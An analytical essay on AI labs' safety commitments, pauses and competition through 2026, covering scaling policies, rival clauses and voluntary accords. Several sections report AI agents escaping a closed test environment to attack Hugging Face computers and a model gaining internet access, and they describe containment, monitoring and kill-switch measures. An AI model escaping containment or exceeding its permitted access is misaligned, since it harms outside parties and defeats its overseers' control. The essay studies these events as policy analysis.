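OpenAI's critics say competition made it test its models less. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that employees had squeezed the safety tests for GPT-4o, a new version of the model behind ChatGPT, into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but admitted the launch had been stressful for its staff. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that staff and outside testers, who once had months to examine new models, were getting days. Thomas treats the reduced testing as OpenAI's response to the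 same competitive problem that Anthropic faced.

Shorter testing isn't always worse. OpenAI said it had automated many of its tests, and a company that has tested several similar models should get faster at it. But some dangers take weeks to find, and automation helps least with dangers nobody has thought of. The reports suggest that OpenAI usually kept to the launch date when it conflicted with the testing schedule, but they don't show that it released anything it knew to be unsafe.

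### Promises with a condition attached

In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy meant to settle some of these decisions in advance. If a model reached a specified level of capability, such as being able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3 required better protection than ASL-2 against misuse and theft of the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. Anthropic left the levels above ASL-3 largely undefined.

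Other companies soon wrote similar frameworks. Anthropic (2026), reviewing its own policy, counts this as a success for the race to the top, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a few months. Governments probably deserve some of the credit. Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024, days before a summit in Seoul where companies promised governments they would publish such frameworks by February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first that month.

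Most of the leading companies also left themselves a way out. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group in London, found 13 organisations with published frameworks. At least six of them compared the danger of their own models with what was already available elsewhere.

| Company | When the comparison appeared | What the framework provides |
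|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2024 | It may lower its safeguards if a rival passes a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025, reworded in September | It may adjust security if public models with similar abilities have weaker security |
| Meta | February 2025 | A model is critical only if a disaster wouldn't happen without that particular model |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to existing tools, including open models |
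| Amazon | February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | It may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones |

Anthropic's first policy allowed it to lower its safeguards only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. A year later, Anthropic wrote that "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival's safeguards were weaker. It would then have to admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act. OpenAI's conditions are tighter. It must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". Amazon's and Microsoft's wording is too vague to show how much a competitor's model would matter.

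These clauses somewhat resemble the trigger strategies that hold a cartel together, since each company holds back until another stops doing so. A trigger strategy works because the punishment hurts the defector, but a developer that has released a model without safeguards may not mind much if its rivals do the same.

### When is it harmless to match a careless rival?

The justification for these clauses is that a safeguard achieves little if anyone can get the same dangerous help from another company. Williams and colleagues think this argument is reasonable in principle but holds only under narrow conditions.

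When one careless model is already available to someone who wants to build a biological weapon, a second adds no danger only if this person already knows that the first can help, can switch to it easily, and gains nothing from using both. The last condition is the least likely to hold, because two models with different strengths may be more useful together than either is alone. Someone might also use a famous chatbot without discovering that an obscure one is more dangerous.

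Accidents are worse, because they increase with the number of users. A careless chatbot that seriously harms one user in a million would harm 50 people if it had 50 million users. If a competitor with 150 million users dropped its own safeguards to match, its chatbot would harm another 150. Each additional model that might escape human control also adds to the total risk. If each of two models has an independent 1 per cent chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2 per cent.

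A company would also have to know how capable its rival's model is and how well the rival protects it. It may struggle to assess even its own models. In 2025 Anthropic couldn't establish whether its new Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for ASL-3. Companies keep some of their safeguards secret, and a company that wants to save money has a reason to underestimate its rivals' safeguards.

Risk could increase greatly even if each judgement were accurate. If companies relaxed their safeguards ten times and each change raised the total risk by 10 per cent, the risk would be about 2.6 times as high. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to accept lower standards because a competitor had killed more passengers. They also warn that a company that recognises a danger but weakens its protection because a rival did may find it harder to argue in court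 that the harm was unforeseeable.

### Anthropic gives up its promise to stop

Until 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Many people took this to mean that the company would pause if necessary, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped the commitment on 24 February 2026.

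Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cites a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as Futurism reported.

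The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. On its own, Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections, publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and publish safety goals that it can revise. Protection against theft by the most capable governments is now mostly an industry-wide recommendation. Anthropic still promises to delay a very capable model in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, though this promise lapses if Anthropic loses its lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk of catastrophe, in which case it will wait until it can contain the risk as well as they have.

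It also promises a significant effort to match any rival's better safeguard if it can do so at similar or lower cost, though it doesn't commit to delaying a model in the meantime. This puts the race to the top in writing for the inexpensive precautions that seemed most likely to spread between firms.

The old policy was conditional too, because of the clause about rivals. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, another GovAI analysis, that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if its rivals didn't follow. For future models, they write, it now starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if its rivals do, or if it has a clear lead.

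That difference matters a lot if everyone adopts the same rule. Suppose three developers each promise to adopt strong safeguards as soon as they have good evidence that the other two have them. If all three start with weak safeguards, they can keep them forever without breaking a promise. Under the old rule, they would all start with strong safeguards and keep them until somebody defected. The unsafe outcome and the safe one are both stable, as one would expect from the folk theorem.

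Anthropic gave up its promise before keeping it had required a pause. The company writes that the situation it fears, in which it would have to stop while reckless rivals went ahead, "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. Similar behavior would follow from the unravelling argument about repeated games with a known ending, because a company that expects to abandon a restraint later has less reason to accept its disadvantages now.

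### The case for dropping it

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting at Anthropic, gives the fullest defence. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the old promise was distorting the company's judgement. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to slow down or stop, which would have badly hurt the company and brought little visible benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models hadn't crossed those thresholds. He doesn't think this pressure led the company to make any unreasonable decisions, but he didn't want it to keep working that way.

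A company that commits itself to stopping if it finds danger has a reason not to find any. Outside testers could reduce this problem if someone other than the company chose and paid them.

Karnofsky also argues that a company can seldom make a convincing public case for stopping. Anthropic put its ASL-3 safeguards in place in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects this uncertain period to last a long time and thinks a company that paused during it might seem to be raising a false alarm.

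He rejects the idea that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks some developers not far behind the leaders would treat a pause by any one company as an opportunity rather than a warning. He doesn't believe that a policy like this will make any frontier company pause or slow down significantly on its own. He helped to invent these policies, but says that a voluntary pause was never one of his main goals for them.

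Williams and Freund were unhappy with the change at first but became more positive. They think it makes the release of unacceptably risky models more likely, but they had already doubted that Anthropic would really pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also point out that Anthropic's argument commits it to campaigning harder for regulation than it seems to be doing, because if no company can hold back alone, somebody has to make them all do it.

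Other people saw the change as a breach of trust. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalls Anthropic employees saying that the policy was an explicit commitment and that outsiders should hold the company to it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some observers now think safety commitments from any AI company are worthless. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that its promise was binding.

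A reputation for keeping promises restrains a company only if the company would lose something by breaking them. Anthropic may have lost some goodwill among people who follow AI safety closely, but there is no sign that many customers or investors left because of the change. It revised the policy three more times by the end of May, according to its list of versions.

### Could a company prove that its models are safe?

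Some people had hoped that developers would eventually make a safety case, a structured argument, which outsiders can check, that a system is very unlikely to cause a disaster. Regulators in some dangerous industries ask for safety cases. There are good reasons to doubt that AI companies will produce convincing ones for the most dangerous models, at least if those models arrive within a few years.

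To show that the risk of an existential disaster from its model is below 0.25 per cent, a company would have to show that nobody, including the most capable governments, is likely to steal the model. RAND has described the security this would take as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. The company would also have to show that the model isn't secretly working against it. Even if unusually good evidence brought the chance of that down to 3 per cent, other safeguards would have to cut the remaining risk by a factor of 12. Earlier AI systems might speed up the necessary research, but then the company would have to show that it could trust those systems.

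A company that couldn't make the case would have to wait, possibly for years, and would drop out of the race. Its leaders probably wouldn't accept that. If they think they are more responsible than their competitors, as most leaders do, they can tell themselves that staying at the frontier makes the world safer. Karnofsky reaches much the same conclusion about Anthropic. He sees no plausible way to meet the old policy's highest standards in time without pausing or doing something just as drastic.

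This argument is weaker if the standard is less strict or the evidence of danger is clearer. A company that can't prove its risk is below 0.25 per cent might still stop if its own leaders put the risk above 50 per cent. Strong government action or an agreement among all the main developers would also weaken the argument, because a company that stopped would no longer fall behind.

### How well have companies kept smaller promises?

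In 2023, the White House persuaded 15 companies to make eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust, and Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke these into 30 specific actions. They gave a company one point for each action that its own public documents showed it had taken by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and action, agreed on about three-quarters, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

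The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Amazon and Meta each scored 67, and Apple came last with 13. The results for individual promises are more informative than the totals.

| Promise | Companies that showed they had kept it (out of 16) |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing safety information | 16 |
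| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with governments | 2 |
| Test for all the dangers on the White House list | 2 |
| Empower their trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps sell them. Far fewer gave evidence of sharing information with governments or empowering their safety teams. Cost can't explain the whole pattern, though, because teaching the public about AI is cheap and no company earned the point for doing it.

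Of the eight commitments, companies scored lowest on protecting model weights from theft. The average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. (Wang and colleagues also give an average of 22.9 per cent, but only 17 is consistent with the individual scores they describe.) Companies scored highest on labelling AI-generated sound and images, with an average of 92 per cent, mostly because many didn't generate either and got the points automatically.

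These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company with excellent security could have scored poorly because it didn't disclose it. Companies also got credit for a helpful step even if they did something else that undermined it. The study has no comparable scores from before 2023, so it can't show whether the commitments changed anything. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other ten companies, but the Forum may have attracted companies that were already more careful.

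At Seoul in 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds. Twenty companies eventually signed. In October 2025, eight months after the deadline for publishing, Williams and colleagues counted 13 organisations with frameworks, 12 of which were signatories. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, asked independent experts to grade seven developers in mid-2025. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, and no company scored above a D for its plans to prevent existential harm.

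None of these scorecards measures whether developers would keep the most important promise here, to stop if they can't contain a model's risks. By spring 2026, no developer had publicly declared that it couldn't contain them, so nobody had seen what a company would do next.

### Caution that lasted

Some precautions survived competition. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first model to trigger Anthropic's ASL-3 protections, after evaluators found that it might help novices build biological weapons, as *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* recounts. Anthropic wasn't sure that the model had crossed the threshold for these protections, but added them anyway. The most important are classifiers, separate systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block anything that looks like help with such weapons.

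The classifiers cost money and annoyed some customers. Anthropic's researchers reported in early 2025 that one version added about 24 per cent to the computing needed to run a model and made it refuse slightly more harmless requests. Karnofsky describes staff in many departments keeping the system running, dealing with complaints and deciding which customers to exempt. A biologist tired of blocked questions could have gone to a competitor. Even so, Anthropic kept the classifiers, and its 2026 policy commits it to protections at least as strong. Some other companies have introduced similar protections.

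Karnofsky is convinced that Anthropic wouldn't have achieved this without something like its policy, because staff knew that the company had publicly set itself the goal and would be embarrassed to miss it. He is less sure that the result was worth the effort. The episode is probably the best evidence that a company's concern for its reputation can make it more careful. But the precaution in this case was difficult but manageable, and Anthropic itself writes that the costs were "reasonable".

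Eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic also made its ASL-3 security requirement easier to meet by no longer covering sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with the skill to steal the model. The company said the dangers in question didn't depend much on theft by insiders. That may be right, but Anthropic can't expect outsiders to take its word for it when it changed the requirement just before having to meet it.

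In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release of a model that anyone could download. He wanted more safety tests first because nobody can recall a model once people have copies. OpenAI released it about three weeks later. The model was free, so the delay cost little revenue, although Chinese developers were gaining users with their own downloadable models.

Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department early in 2026 was a harder test. Anthropic lost business to OpenAI rather than give way on safety, but in the same few months it dropped its promise to pause. The size of the possible losses may explain the difference. Refusing one customer, even a very large one, limits the loss, and it may win the respect of other customers and of researchers Anthropic wants to hire. A pause would have held back everything the company sells for as long as its rivals kept going.

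## Did the pauses and pledges of 2026 hold?

On 7 April 2026, six weeks after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, but did not release it to the public. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software and working out how to exploit them. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair their software before criminals had anything comparable. It offered the participants up to $100 million worth of free use.

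Anthropic lost some sales by limiting access to Mythos, though probably not many at first, because several of the customers who would have paid most for it were already in the programme. The model was also expensive to run, so Anthropic may not have had the chips to offer it to everyone. And news stories about a model too dangerous to sell were good advertising, as OpenAI had discovered with GPT-2.

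Even so, Glasswing is better evidence of restraint than GPT-2 was, because by 2026 Anthropic had a large business and close competitors. The delay also had the clear purpose of giving companies time to repair flaws the model could find. A model can do much less harm once those flaws are repaired, so waiting a few months is useful even if a rival is about to catch up. A pause to wait for better safety research has no such obvious end.

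A week later, OpenAI copied the arrangement instead of exploiting it, offering its own cybersecurity model only to customers it had vetted. By August, both companies were releasing some models first to selected partners, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The race to the top seems to have worked here, but the precaution let both companies keep selling to some of their best customers.

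Other developers accepted a different kind of check in May. According to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026), Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let a centre in the Commerce Department examine new models before their public release. That needn't delay a release, but it gives officials a chance to object.

### OpenAI stops while Anthropic carries on

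That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment and attacked computers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Other developers had milder incidents of the same kind. In response, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use the internet. It restored some of this use fairly quickly in a more limited form, then reviewed the other projects one at a time.

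On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had gone further. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was much of the work on a model called Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI had concluded that Astra might have reached "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework.

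The pause was short, but OpenAI also accepted a lasting demand on its computing power. It now monitors its stronger models whenever they use tools in training or testing, which adds about 20 per cent to the computing those models use. With a fixed supply of chips, that leaves 1/1.2, or about 83 per cent, for the work itself. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company wrote of "great cost and delays" but gave no figure.

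Anthropic didn't follow OpenAI in holding back. Only days earlier, according to The Next Web, it had published a 186-page risk report and argued that it didn't need to slow down as long as its safeguards held. For part of August, then, OpenAI held back while its closest rival openly declined to, and that doesn't seem to have made OpenAI resume work sooner.

That is encouraging, but OpenAI had a pressing reason to stop that had little to do with the long run. A developer whose agents have just broken out of their environment has to repair it, because another breakout might damage the developer's own systems or lead to legal action. Stopping to make that repair doesn't show that a developer would restrain itself for the sake of its long-run interests.

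OpenAI also did not have to give up Astra because of the pause. By October, AFP reported that an engineer had used the model to decode a letter to one of Napoleon's generals, and OpenAI released an improved version in November. Astra had better safeguards by then, which was the purpose of the pause, but the public was using it only about two months after the warning about it.

### Nine hours in September

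In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called on the whole industry to slow down. He defined pacing as building AI slowly enough that companies have time to make each model safe and outsiders can confirm they have. He ruled out halting training altogether.

He gave two reasons. AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors since about the summer, and the Hugging Face incident had convinced him that a more capable group of agents, with the same disregard for instructions, might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because nobody could have learned much about dangerous AI from the models of the time. He wrote that current models offer plenty to study, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

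His plan had three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first. Evaluators inside the company would help rivals trust its later promises, as Fudenberg and Koh suggested, but they don't slow anything down.

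Berkowitz (2026) gives the times of the replies in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk, who runs xAI as part of SpaceX, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed at 12:30 that the industry needed to pace the frontier. Hassabis wrote at 7 p.m. that the direction was correct but the details needed work. Nobody named a speed or a date, and Berkowitz observed that the companies still had to agree on what "slow" meant.

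In mid-August, Anthropic saw no need to slow down, but four weeks later its chief executive thought everyone had to slow down. Both of his reasons already existed in August, but since then the evaluation group METR had published an investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone. Members of Congress had also noticed, with 51 days left before the midterm elections, that they could win votes by cracking down on AI.

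The two positions don't directly contradict each other, because the August statement concerned a pause in Anthropic's own work, while the essay asked for slower progress across the industry. But the timing suggests that public alarm and the prospect of a law mattered at least as much as anything Anthropic had learned about its models.

Anthropic and OpenAI both kept the pledge to let evaluators in. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He added that the company didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before acting on safety. On 16 November, nine weeks after the essay, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside groups were starting work: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. It also set out protocols for settling disputes,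 disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. Anthropic had begun working with evaluators too. Musk and Hassabis had not made such specific promises.

### A second pause and a White House accord

OpenAI paused work again eight days after the endorsements. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and testing its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes what the company changed. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and the company's strongest models continually look for holes in the containment. A central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

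Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. That is believable, because no law required OpenAI to stop, its rivals didn't stop with it, and the pause covered the models that mattered most to its future. But the pause lasted less than two weeks, and OpenAI kept selling the models it had already released. It also held its annual developer conference on 29 September, during the pause.

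On the same day, Altman's company, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary and says it covers subjects including internal controls, audits and board oversight. These commitments are about supervision, and a company could keep all of them while developing AI as fast as it liked.

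*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that control standards and board reviews are due in January. These deadlines were still ahead in early December, so the accord had neither held nor failed by then.

Whether a company has an outside auditor on 1 January should be easier to check than the White House commitments of 2023. It will take much longer to learn whether the auditor can find anything or get the company to act on it.

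The accord is poor evidence of self-restraint in any case. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving it legal force. Companies that sign a voluntary agreement in front of the president, knowing he may make it compulsory, aren't acting purely on their own judgement.

### Six weeks and fourteen days

Anthropic announced on 30 November, in the second of Amodei's two essays on pacing, that it had delayed pretraining its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January". Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its makers intend. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision, whereas incidents had prompted both of OpenAI's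 pauses.

Amodei announced Anthropic's six-week training delay less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He said the company would wait longer if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

It's hard for an outsider to tell how much Anthropic gave up. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted the passage on the forum LessWrong, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one commenter wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one group of models and would spend the time refining them. The suspicion is reasonable, since the company had introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Another commenter replied that somebody inside would expose the delay if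 it were a cover for racing ahead. That would probably catch an outright lie, but not a real delay that happened to suit the company's schedule. Only people who had seen the original schedule, possibly including the embedded evaluators, could rule that out.

Even a genuine six-week delay to a large training run may delay dangerous AI by much less than six weeks. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress gives a median delay to dangerous capabilities of two or three days. Anthropic's researchers keep working while the training run waits, so they can improve existing models and start the run with better methods. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay, but its estimate would have to be too low by a factor of five for the delay to reach two weeks.

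Amodei also promised that after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable. This promise, which Anthropic calls an experiment, sounds smaller than his other one but may have a larger effect. Amodei would like the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first. The table gives the AI Futures Project's median estimates of what such waits would achieve.

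| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

A waiting period achieves more than a one-time postponement of a training run because it applies again to each new model. The estimates are very uncertain. They are also generous because they are based on the longer wait counting from January 2027 and covering every small improvement to a model, and on the shorter one staying in force throughout the period in which AI is taking over its own development.

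The wait that Amodei would impose by law is four to six times as long as the 14 days. That ratio roughly indicates how much more restraint he is willing to accept if his rivals have to accept it too.

### OpenAI's proposal for limits

OpenAI published its own proposals on the same day as Amodei's essay. Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable AI can become relative to people. A company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control.

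The proposed measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the word that really comes next at position *i*, its perplexity over *n* words is

**exp(−(1/*n*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ)**

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested such a limit a week earlier and published the company's scores, a useful step that a company can take without waiting for others.

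Perplexity has the advantage of being a single number that anyone with access to a model can calculate. But reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within a perplexity limit while its models grew more dangerous. A limit would also give companies a reason to make their models look less capable than they are, and it's easy to make a model predict badly on a known test. OPEC members have similarly underreported their oil output to appear to meet their quotas.

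Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Without those details, the proposal can't yet restrain anybody. *People must remain in control of the future*, the OpenAI post containing the proposal, also praises commercial competition for driving progress and calls it "imperative" to keep building smarter AI.

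### What the other developers did

Google, Meta and xAI announced no comparable delay. In an interview that The News International reported on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI that helps to build its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Amodei had given this trend as his first reason for slowing down, in the essay that Hassabis had endorsed. Musk had also agreed with the essay, within an hour or so. By 10 November he was predicting that his next big model, Grok 5, would overtake Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months, according to International Business Times UK.

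Neither man had made a promise precise enough to break. Meta was not among the companies that endorsed the essay that Saturday, and its main commitment was the White House accord. At the signing, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed that the public needs to be confident that the technology works as intended.

Chinese developers didn't join in either. Berkowitz wrote in September that nobody in China was having the same kind of moment. By early December, the best model that anyone could download was Chinese, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by Sebastian Raschka's reckoning in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

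Amodei had allowed for this in his first essay, where he wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China. If they slowed down more, Chinese projects that hadn't slowed down would pull ahead. In November, he estimated that American companies rarely lead by more than 6 to 12 months. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead, so Anthropic could repeat its delay only a few times before reaching the limit its chief executive had set.

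### Why did they slow down?

Alarm best explains OpenAI's pauses. The company stopped the activities in which its own models had escaped, and resumed them when it had better containment. Marketing doesn't explain the pauses, since a company doesn't improve its image by admitting that its agents attacked somebody else's computers. Marketing could explain more of Glasswing, and some of the essays.

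The September endorsements look more like an attempt to influence the law. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Members of Congress were begging the Speaker of the House to keep them in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and ban the most advanced AI. Drug companies may have held their prices down for a similar reason during the debate over President Clinton's health-care reform.

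One LessWrong commenter noticed that Anthropic's six weeks would end at about the time a new Congress took its seats. But a company that only wanted to escape strict rules would ask for a weak federal law that stopped states from passing stronger ones. Amodei instead wants federal law to be a floor that most state laws can exceed, and he doesn't want compliance with it to protect companies from lawsuits.

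The hope of binding rivals fits his proposals better. *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a Council on Foreign Relations interview with its fellow Connor Martin, describes Anthropic and OpenAI as stuck in a kind of prisoner's dilemma and asking governments to make sure that if one slowed down, the other would too. In July, 1,134 employees of AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic had made a similar appeal, and in September Altman told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards.

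OpenAI promised in September to work with other companies on industry standards "with or without government support". It also said it would argue for international rules on when development should slow or stop.

RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, defends Anthropic's refusal to go further alone as a rational bet. Suppose Anthropic's leaders think AI has an 80 per cent chance of turning out well if they stay in front, and a 60 per cent chance if someone else leads. Stopping alone then makes things worse unless it persuades the others to slow down too. If a general slowdown would raise the chance to 95 per cent (a figure added here for illustration), Anthropic should stop only if it thinks the others are more than 57 per cent likely to follow. But every developer can use this argument to justify its own decision to continue.

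Long-run profit explains less of what happened. If investors had thought that racing might ruin the industry, they should have welcomed the news that its leaders wanted to slow down, but AI shares fell that week. Other frightening news may have contributed, but the fall does not support the idea that markets reward restraint. Companies in 2026 seem to have acted for more immediate reasons, to repair their own systems and to have some influence over the laws they expected.

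### A bid for protection, or too little?

David Sacks, a former Trump official who is prominent in Silicon Valley, suspected the companies of wanting the law to protect them from competitors. On 12 September, he challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season stunt.

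The suspicion has some basis. Audits and resident evaluators are a small expense for a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue, but a serious one for a newcomer trying to reach the frontier. Amodei also supports three bills meant to hold back Chinese developers, which would help Anthropic's business whether or not they improved national security.

But Sacks had proposed a fair test, and both companies have partly passed it. OpenAI stopped training eight days after his challenge, though it did so because of an incident. Anthropic postponed its training run before any law required it to. Companies that only wanted protection would have had little reason to do either. Sacks didn't say how much voluntary pacing would satisfy him. He had been arguing that slowing down would let adversaries catch up, so a pause that set the companies back further might have pleased him even less.

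The AI Futures Project has the opposite complaint. Lifland welcomes the waiting period and the embedded evaluators, but thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so the slowdown would probably have to be international. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. He also wants governments to be able to block dangerous models, because he doesn't trust companies to weigh the risks of their own work in the public's interest.

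Amodei replies that stopping is "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first and because he thinks AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how hard the safety problem is. Delays of a few weeks or months are worth having if another year of research would solve most of the problem, but they hardly matter if it will take ten years.

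Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts both the strategy and the size of the steps. He argues that by trying to lead, Anthropic draws other companies into a race for superintelligence as well as a race to the top, and he calls what Anthropic regards as the top "woefully inadequate". On Amodei's claim that the company has often given up revenue for its principles, he says it sometimes does the right thing at a cost and sometimes doesn't. He also has a small worry about the hiring mechanism. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may say they care about its safety practices, which would give rivals an exaggerated idea of how much those practices matter to recruits.

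These two critics are more convincing than Sacks about what the companies did in 2026, because the steps were small by almost any measure. But the companies could not necessarily have gone much further alone.

### How far the evidence goes

The table applies the four tests from the beginning to the main episodes.

| | Did the developer give anything up? | Could rivals take advantage? | Did it last? | Other likely reasons |
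|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Some sales | Yes, but OpenAI copied it | Selective releases continued in August | Publicity, shortage of chips |
| OpenAI's pause, announced in August | Two weeks of training, plus a lasting cost in computing | Yes, and Anthropic carried on | Partly; the monitoring continued | Repairs after an incident |
| OpenAI's pause, September | Less than two weeks of training and testing | Yes | Until it had better containment | Repairs after an incident |
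| White House accord | Little so far | Not the other five signatories | First deadline is 31 December | Pressure from the government |
| Anthropic's delay, November | At least six weeks, if it would otherwise have started in November | Yes | Not over yet | Expected legislation |

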